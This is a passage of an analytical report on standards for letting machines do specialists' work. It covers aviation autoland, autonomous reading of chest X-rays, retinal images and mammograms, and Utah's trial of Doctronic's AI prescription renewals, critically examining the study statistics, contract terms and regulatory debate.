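The figure of 100 was only a convenient assumption. One in a billion is therefore the allowance for a single kind of failure, not for the whole aircraft, and there is no special reason to use it outside aviation. A prescribing system with three kinds of failure that could kill a patient would need a different calculation.

Nobody could prove such rates by flying, because the rule of three requires 30 million landings without an accident to show a rate of one in ten million. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often parts fail, and they add backups to lower it. If two independent channels each fail in one landing in 10,000, both fail on the same landing once in 100 million.

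Trials and simulations test whether a design copes with difficult conditions. *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, covers systems that guide a pilot's landing through a head-up display. It accepts 80 simulated approaches, with wind from eight directions, as evidence that such a system copes with strong winds. No more than 20% may end in a go-around, where the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. This limit works like a minimum for coverage, because at least 80% of the approaches must end in a landing. Even 80 approaches without an error could not rule out an error rate of 3%, so the test provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

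Accident records can also make pilots look easier to replace than they are. The Air Current cites an analysis by NASA scientist Jon Holbrook in which airline pilots dealt with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. That amounts to more than 157,000 interventions for every serious accident to which pilot error contributed. Most of those malfunctions would probably have been harmless, but if even one in 1,000 would have caused an accident, removing the pilots without replacing them would cause about 157 accidents for each one it prevented.

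Pilots remained in the cockpit after automatic landing was introduced. *Single-pilot airline operations* quotes a British law that requires at least two pilots on larger public-transport aircraft. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) calls for autonomous flight to have safety equivalent to that of crewed aircraft, and for legal means of attributing civil and criminal liability.

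### What carries over to general-purpose models

| Task | Standard | Compared with humans | Who kept a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to shock | Absolute, by rhythm | No human comparator | A rescuer, who decides when to attach the device |
| Clearing smears | Relative to existing laboratory practice | Better at finding abnormal slides | Supervised laboratory staff |
| Checking doses | Relative to pharmacists | About equal | The pharmacist, for clinical decisions |
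| Landing | Absolute, based on pilots' record | About ten times stricter | The pilots |

Regardless of how the software works, a regulator of AI prescribing could follow the AHA in setting a separate goal for each type of error, with a much stricter limit on dangerous renewals than on needless refusals. It could also require a period in which nobody acts on the system's decisions, as in the defibrillator trial.

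An absolute standard suits heart rhythms because there are only a few types and experts can usually agree on them. It is harder to apply to prescribing, which involves thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, many of them rare, so nobody could set and test a goal for each. It is more practical to compare the system with doctors on the same cases and set absolute limits for the few errors that could kill.

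A language model can be kept to a scope as narrow as an AED's only if something other than the model enforces it. An AED can only analyse a heart rhythm and give a shock, but a general-purpose language model will answer almost any question. The operator would need conventional software that blocks any drug or type of patient outside the approval, as well as reliable information about the patient. A bystander has no reason to pretend that somebody has collapsed, but a patient who wants a drug may lie about his symptoms.

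Aviation's method of multiplying failure rates is the least applicable to AI. It works for parts that wear out or break independently, but different AI models make some of the same errors. The method still suits the conventional parts of an AI service, such as servers and backup power.

All three machines changed slowly enough for regulators to examine each change. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for AutoPap lists 24 supplements to the original approval, and the newer cervical system must keep its algorithm locked. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. It could meet the same condition by keeping a fixed copy, but it would then go without improvements until someone had tested them.

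Defibrillators are the closest precedent for letting a machine decide without a professional, but also the easiest to apply too broadly. The Heart and Stroke Foundation's *Public Access to Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* says laws across Canada protect people from liability when they use one to save a life. That makes sense when the patient will probably die before an expert arrives. A patient renewing blood-pressure tablets can usually wait a day for a doctor, so the case for protecting whoever operates an AI system that renews the prescription is much weaker.

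## Evidence from medical images read without a specialist

Medical imaging has produced the best evidence about AI doing a specialist's work alone, partly because the task is narrow. Mammograms, for example, come in standard views, and the first decision about each one is only whether the woman needs more tests. Hospitals also keep their images, so developers have large archives to train and test on.

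Mistakes also tend to be discovered later. If a radiologist passes a mammogram as normal and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer a year later, researchers can check whether the tumour was visible on the original image. Cancers that appear between screenings are called interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20–30% of them could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram.

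### Who may interpret a mammogram

US federal rules allow only doctors to interpret mammograms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines an "interpreting physician" as a licensed physician who meets further requirements, which eCFR's *Quality standards* lists. Before reading mammograms independently, a doctor needs a suitable specialist certificate or at least three months of formal training in mammography. The doctor also needs 60 hours of mammography education and must have read 240 examinations under direct supervision within six months. After that, the doctor must read at least 960 examinations every two years. Anyone who falls behind must return to supervised reading before working alone again.

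These requirements, like those for most licences, concern training and practice, not accuracy. Software that missed no cancers would not qualify, because it is not a licensed physician.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

The most striking figures in favour of autonomous reading come from a Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023). It tested a commercial system, ChestLink, on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults taken at four hospitals in January 2020. The system separated the X-rays it was highly confident were normal from all the rest. Three chest radiologists, whose readings served as the reference standard, judged 1,100 X-rays abnormal, including 617 with critical findings, and 429 normal.

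| | AI | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films flagged (sensitivity) | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critical films flagged | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Normal films passed (specificity) | 28.0% | 91.8% |

The last row explains much of the first two. Software of this kind usually scores how abnormal each film looks, and somebody sets the score below which it calls a film normal. ChestLink's cut-off was very low, so it caught nearly every abnormal film but passed only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the films in the study, and radiologists would still have had to read almost all the others.

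Comparing sensitivity means little when two readers flag such different numbers of films. ChestLink flagged 1,399 of the 1,529, or 91.5%. Flagging 91.5% of the films at random would have caught about 91.5% of the abnormal ones, 19 percentage points more than the radiologists caught. ChestLink did much better than that, so it has skill, but the table cannot show that it reads X-rays better than a radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* quotes the researchers as saying that a radiologist could probably match the software by being equally cautious, but that this would be useless in practice.

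The comparison also favours the AI because the hospitals' radiologists do not routinely report unimportant findings. Of the 299 abnormal films they "missed", 190 had only findings of this kind. Counting those as correct would raise the radiologists' sensitivity from 72% to about 90%. This practice is less likely to explain why they missed 39 of the 597 critical films.

The films the system cleared matter most to a hospital deciding whether to let it report alone. Of these 130 films, ten were abnormal and one was critical, showing a subtle sign of pneumonia. That is a critical miss rate of 0.8%, but with so few films the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. The hospital would also want to know how often radiologists miss critical findings on the same films, which are presumably among the easiest. The system looked most useful for outpatients, correctly clearing 11.6% of their films, compared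 with 6.2% for other patients.

### Eye screening in primary care

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so without a machine many of them would not be examined. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the AI system IDx-DR could decide, without a specialist, which patients to refer.

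The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same patients, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and held the results so that the maker could not change either.

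Among the 819 patients with complete results, IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded the paper's stated goals of 85% and 82.5%, but the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The trial therefore did not establish that the system catches at least 85% of cases.

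Working alone, IDx-DR missed one case in eight, but the misses were mostly milder cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough.

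An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. The ten-point drop occurred partly because amateur photographers took the pictures, and partly because the reference standard could detect disease that the system's images did not show. A regulator who had relied on the laboratory result would have expected about a quarter as many misses as actually occurred.

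The trial also shows that a narrow system used in place of a specialist can miss signs of other diseases. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. It was not designed to look for glaucoma, but an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might well have noticed the enlargement.

### Two Swedish mammography trials

European screening programmes generally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so AI can replace one of them, replace both, or decide which mammograms need two. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which tested the first two options, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious,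 two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 |

The non-inferiority margin allowed a combination to find up to 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists, about 38 fewer in this trial. The researchers chose 15% because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. This basis is sensible, though it accepts an existing weakness of screening. AI alone passed comfortably, since the confidence interval ruled out its finding more than 7% fewer cancers.

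Using AI alone would have changed which women's cancers were found, which the totals do not show. It would have missed cancers in 23 women whom the radiologists flagged, and found cancers in 19 women whom both radiologists missed. Because AI and radiologists missed different cancers, one radiologist working with AI did better than two radiologists.

"AI alone" is also not quite accurate, because radiologists would still have decided whom to recall. The AI would have acted autonomously only when it classified a mammogram as normal, which it did for 94% of the women. The fall in recalls is probably exaggerated too. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists discussing it knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong, which seems to have made them more likely to dismiss the flag. Without those colleagues' readings, they would probably recall more women and might find more cancers.

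ScreenTrustCAD could not measure how many cancers all three readers missed. A larger trial, MASAI, did follow women after screening, but it tested AI as an aid to radiologists. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

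Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The margin allowed an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group passed narrowly. News reports that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% go too far, given the width of that interval.

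Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and others might never have. Finding these 76 cancers would have raised measured sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78% even if none of them would have appeared as interval cancers.

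The group without AI provides a rough miss rate for radiologists. If 20–30% of its 93 interval cancers were visible at screening, pairs of radiologists missed 19 to 28 cancers they could have found, or about 7–10% of the total. An AI system that reads mammograms without a radiologist should be judged against that figure.

Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists. The four studies differ in how close they came to testing that:

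| Study | Role tested for the AI | What happened in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Autonomous, for normal films | The software read old films that radiologists had already reported |
| Abràmoff and colleagues | Autonomous | Clinics never saw the AI's decisions |
| Dembrower and colleagues | Autonomous for normal mammograms, or one of two readers | Two radiologists also read nearly every mammogram |
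| Gommers and colleagues | Assistive | At least one radiologist read every mammogram |

In all of these studies, specialists still read the images that the AI system had classified as normal. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means the studies measured the accuracy of the software and not the safety of a service that depends on it.

### AI that writes the report

Newer systems write a full report in ordinary language instead of sorting images into two groups. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a 2025 study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues in Seoul, who tested a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. Under the standard criterion, which allowed minor revisions, seven chest radiologists accepted 88.4% of the AI's reports and 89.2% of reports by radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under a stricter criterion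 that allowed no revisions, they accepted 66.8% of the AI's reports and 75.7% of the radiologists'.

Only the strict criterion is relevant to autonomous use, because somebody has to make even minor revisions. The AI was clearly worse on that criterion. But the panel also wanted changes to nearly a quarter of the radiologists' reports, so some of its objections were probably about style or emphasis. The AI flagged 81.2% of the X-rays that needed follow-up, against 59.4% for the radiologists, but it also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 81% against 93.6%. As in Denmark, part of its higher sensitivity came from flagging more X-rays overall.

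These results do not carry over to other products. Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, compared four models that generate reports. She said in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that 28% to 67% of a model's reports were acceptable, and that 5% to 55% contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in what the model was given, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that never took place. She expected developers to solve this problem very soon. Models have improved quickly since, so the worst of these figures may already be out of date.

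### The 2025 debate on autonomous reading

In December 2025 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a debate on whether AI should interpret chest X-rays without a radiologist. Saurabh Jha, of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that it should. He said that doctors now use chest X-rays to manage known diseases and check the position of tubes, rather than to make diagnoses. In Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he compares the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist verifies. For X-rays taken at the bedside, he would have the AI report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs look better or worse, and any collapsed lung. According to Klenske, he also argued that using AI makes little sense if a radiologist has to check every film.

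Warren Gefter, from the same university, replied that current models were not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. He cited a model that reported an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. He also said that autonomous reading would need a method for continuously detecting any decline in performance in real time, and that none existed.

Gefter and Jha agreed on more than the debate's format suggests. Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal films or screening for tuberculosis where there are few doctors, and he was willing to let AI read the cases where its confidence was highest. Jha wanted radiologists to remain responsible for quality control. They disagreed mainly about what a chest X-ray is for. Jha's comparison with a blood count fits an intensive care patient whose breathing tube has just been moved, but it fits poorly for a smoker with a new cough,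 whose X-ray may show the first sign of cancer. His argument therefore supports autonomous use only for particular kinds of request with a short, fixed list of findings.

In an informal poll by the society's bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. An impromptu poll of the audience suggested that wide-ranging autonomous reading could be 20 years away.

### Autonomous readers that regulators have authorised

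Some places already allow AI to read medical images on its own for narrow tasks. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinal system, the first time it had let an AI system make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* adds that a second retinal system, EyeArt, was cleared in 2020, and that IDx-DR's manufacturer reports over 1,000 clinics using its product. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the manufacturer ran at eight clinics when it adapted IDx-DR to a cheaper handheld camera, which photographs less of the retina.

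In 2022, ChestLink received a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety requirements. According to STEMGeeks' *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, it is allowed to send out reports on X-rays it classifies as completely healthy, while a radiologist reads the others. The Verge reported that the British company behold.ai said it had received clearance in 2020 to diagnose normal chest X-rays, but that UK regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

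Mammography followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and that Vara's main study tested the software as support for radiologists, not as a replacement for them. That study, which the company funded, followed more than 460,000 women in Germany and found more cancers when AI supported the radiologists, which is good evidence that the software can recognise cancer.

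Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, which tracks each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every image at that site. This at least partly answers Gefter's objection. The system might detect within days that a new scanner was causing errors, but a gradual increase in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. If a site that screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds ten cancers began to miss a fifth of them, it would need about 14 months of results to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from chance variation.

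Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately, and MedTech Dive reports that its introduction will depend on each country's guidelines.

In the United States, the FDA decisions on chest X-rays reported in 2026 concern software that assists doctors. In September the FDA cleared software that helps doctors detect and locate abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). It also gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two products that draft reports. One covers more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the other in November. For mammograms, a federal rule also requires an interpreting physician to read each one, so even if the FDA authorised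 software like Vara's, clinics would still need a physician until the rule changed.

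## Utah's trials of prescribing by AI

Utah can let AI systems perform a reserved task without first changing the law that reserves it. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run trials of AI products that state rules would otherwise block. The Office and the agency that regulates the profession can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company, in which the state promises not to enforce named rules against the company during a trial. The rules still apply to everyone else, and the Office can end a trial at any time for any reason.

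The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot gives people health information and now also renews prescriptions. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce made it public in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. There, the state senator who sponsored the law behind these trials said the partnership followed the principle of "doctor, not device". The contract's later phases seem to conflict with that principle, because they let the system renew a prescription before any doctor has seen the case.

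### The rules Utah does not enforce

The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows Doctronic's system to authorise renewals of Utah residents' prescriptions. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed, for this use only, not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct, which normally stop anyone without a licence from practising. It also relaxed the telehealth rules, so the system counts as having taken a proper clinical history if it follows the procedure in the company's proposal, and it does not have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them. The company did promise to log every decision so that others can review it.

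A doctor's name still appears on each prescription. The Division promised not to discipline a doctor whose only reliance on the system is being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. This last condition presumably keeps doctors who treat patients under the ordinary rules. But a named prescriber who phones a patient about a worrying answer could also lose the protection, while one who never looks at the case keeps it.

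In the Doctronic trial, the Division has promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who only lends a name to prescriptions, though patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is therefore misleading about this trial when it assures patients that licensed professionals remain responsible for what the tool does and that the licensing standards for them are "untouched". Once Doctronic's system is in autonomous use, the doctor's name on a prescription, unlike a lawyer's signature on a court filing, will not represent that the signer has applied their own judgement.

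The contract limits the system to a list of 192 medicines, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamins. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

### How a renewal works

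The company's proposal, which forms part of the contract, sets out the procedure:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside company. This is meant to stop people from using several accounts to collect extra medicine.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches. If it cannot, it turns the patient away with an address for technical support.
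3. The system searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
5. If the answers fit its guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

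The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, reports a charge of $4 per renewal.

The first three steps check the patient's claims against something outside the conversation, but the fourth depends largely on what the patient knows and is willing to say. A man whose kidneys have got worse since his last blood test can answer every question honestly and still get a drug that is no longer safe for him. Other patients may lie. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops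 prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. The conclusion about typical users is reassuring, but it doesn't address the deliberate misuse that the testers were examining.

### The company's 500-case study

Doctronic's main evidence when it applied was *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study whose authors include the company's two founders. It compared the system with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. According to the company's summary in the contract, the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed judged the system's performance better in 36.1% of them. The summary does not include how often they preferred the clinician.

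The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases, but the treatment plans failed to align in only four. In at least 90 cases, then, the system and the clinician named different illnesses but chose treatments that counted as aligned. This might be because different illnesses can call for the same treatment, as doctors often give the same advice for a cold as for mild flu. It might also be because the study defined "aligned" generously. Either way, the 99.2% figure measures how often the treatment plans aligned, not how often the system correctly identified what was wrong with the patient.

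The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. A doctor in urgent care has to diagnose a new complaint, while a doctor renewing a prescription has to notice any change that makes an old drug unsuitable. Deseret News (2026) nonetheless included the company's 99% figure among the key points of its story about the renewal service, where readers could easily mistake it for the accuracy of renewals. The study gave the state some reason to think the chatbot could interview patients competently, but no estimate of how often it would renew a prescription it should have refused.

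### Three phases and no pass mark

The contract originally divided the trial into three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first phase is assistive and the other two are autonomous. The contract names benchmarks for each phase but sets no required score for any of them. One benchmark for the first phase is how often doctors agree with the system. Another is the share of eligible requests that the system approves, so a system that approved everything would score perfectly. The third phase adds patient satisfaction and speed. Without required scores, the Office has to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them, which a margin fixed in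 advance is meant to prevent.

Accounts of when the first phase ends differ because the rule changed. Dinsmore reports that doctors must verify the first 250 renewals of each drug class, and the Office confirms that it amended the contract this way. Previously the whole trial could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines moves separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must still approve each move.

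Requiring doctors to check 250 renewals in each drug group is an improvement. Under the old rule, the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners on its own after 250 renewals that were mostly for statins and vitamins. If the groups match the nine classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will now check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the system may renew every drug on the list on its own.

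There will still be little evidence about any single drug. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 medicines, so 250 cases would average around six renewals for each. Even if none of the 250 contains an error, they can rule out only an error rate above 1.2%. The rule also counts prescriptions now, whereas the original contract counted patients. Someone who renews three heart drugs in one evening would count three times, although any mistake about that person's health might affect all three decisions.

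According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only a 10% sample of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires doctors to review every decision. The Office's list of changes to the contract does not include a reduction in review. If ten of the first 1,000 autonomous renewals were wrong, a full review by competent doctors could find all ten, while a 10% sample would include only one of them on average.

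### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were still approving every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor agreed in 97% of the cases where the system recommended renewal. Doctors judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

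For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the system did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

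A single doctor therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of all requests.

The 97% figure is the least informative of the results, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the system. The second review could therefore only raise the score. If the second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the system's recommendations. The reported score could then have been 86% or 97%, depending on whether one doctor's approval was enough.

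The first doctor's 9% isn't an error rate either, because doctors disagree with each other and some who ask for another blood test are being too careful. The trial could separate these explanations by having the same reviewers assess renewals from the system and from ordinary doctors, without knowing which were which. If they also queried 9% of the doctors' renewals, the system would look about as good as the doctors. The published results include no such comparison.

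Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. Neither does TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which reports the same percentages. The number matters because a smaller sample leaves more uncertainty about the true rate of recommendations that neither doctor would agree with. With 100 requests, the system would have made 72 recommendations, including two that neither doctor agreed with, and the results would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5%. With 1,000 requests and the same percentages, the upper limit would be a little over 4%.

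The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to learn that a patient had kidney disease, both reviewers could reasonably approve the renewal, and the state would record a success. An independent doctor reading the same transcript would make the same mistake. To find such errors, reviewers would need the patient's full medical record or information about what happened to the patient afterwards.

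After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. But the contract requires the company to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", and patients who suffer side effects may never connect them to a renewal or tell Doctronic. The Office wrote that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

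Defenders saw the results as a good start. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called them "very reasonable" and quoted the founders' argument that an AI consultation costing a few dollars today will cost pennies in a few years. The Office welcomed the system's excess caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would increase coverage and might well help patients, since almost 9% of all requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. However, the tuned system would make decisions that the old one had left to doctors, so the 91% agreement rate would no longer apply to it.

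### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may notice a new interaction. They also argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

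The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It describes the board as advisory and adds in a footnote that its members should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. It also invites the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals.

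The reply addresses the danger to patients in April but not the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor's assessment. The trial was designed to lead to such renewals, so it cannot be defended indefinitely on the grounds that they have not started. The complaint about consultation also seems fair, because Doctronic's proposal promised to share its benchmark results with the board and presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that a panel of five AI specialists, none of whom was a doctor, oversaw the program.

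The board's account of what happens at each renewal is more doubtful. It describes good practice, but a trial should compare the system with the renewals patients actually get. The state made this point two weeks later, when it considered what information the system should have about a patient.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and preserve doctors' oversight. By then the Office had set up a joint working group with the board, which now comments on proposals before the state approves them.

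### Whether the system needs the patient's medical record

Critics had pointed out that Doctronic's system could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts holds little more than a list of what pharmacies have dispensed. A full record may also contain test results, hospital letters and diagnoses that the patient forgot to mention, such as a recent pregnancy or new kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered three responses:

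- **Option A:** require either the record or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal.
- **Option B:** recommend both, but let patients decline and record their reasons.
- **Option C:** change nothing.

The Office chose Option B. Its best argument was that demanding a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that existing services don't meet. Doctors in busy practices often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency supply of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The Office admitted that it had little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats, and that pharmacists and emergency doctors at least see the patient.

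The Office's other arguments are weaker. It claimed that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But the same memorandum gives kidney tests for people taking metformin as an example of the record's value, and metformin is on the list. The memorandum also mentions thyroid tests, and the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

The Office also worried that Option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those people could have qualified through a free telehealth appointment, so Option A would have excluded only patients who declined the appointment or could not manage one. The Office did not estimate how many patients that would be.

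There is still a serious case for easier renewals. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, which he said can include being unable to afford the drug. An AI renewal can help patients who have run out of refills, but not those who can't afford the drug or who stop taking it because of side effects. The trial would have to measure how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, but the Office has postponed most measures of benefit to later phases.

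The memorandum proposed much stricter checks for the riskiest drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system should ask about bleeding, symptoms of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer is yes. Patients should also have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum proposed similar visits for patients on long-term steroids or the diuretic chlorthalidone. For these drugs, the Office in effect adopted a version of the requirement it had just rejected for the rest. Its later list of contract changes includes the removal of flecainide but not these checks, which Doctronic may have adopted without an amendment.

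### Legion, Nolla and the October agreements

Utah has since signed agreements with several other companies. Legion Health and August AI, like Doctronic, may only renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Office says the approved lists in these trials range from roughly 20 to 200 medicines, and none includes a controlled substance. Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. August AI and Expect Fitness had not yet begun when ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) appeared on 8 October.

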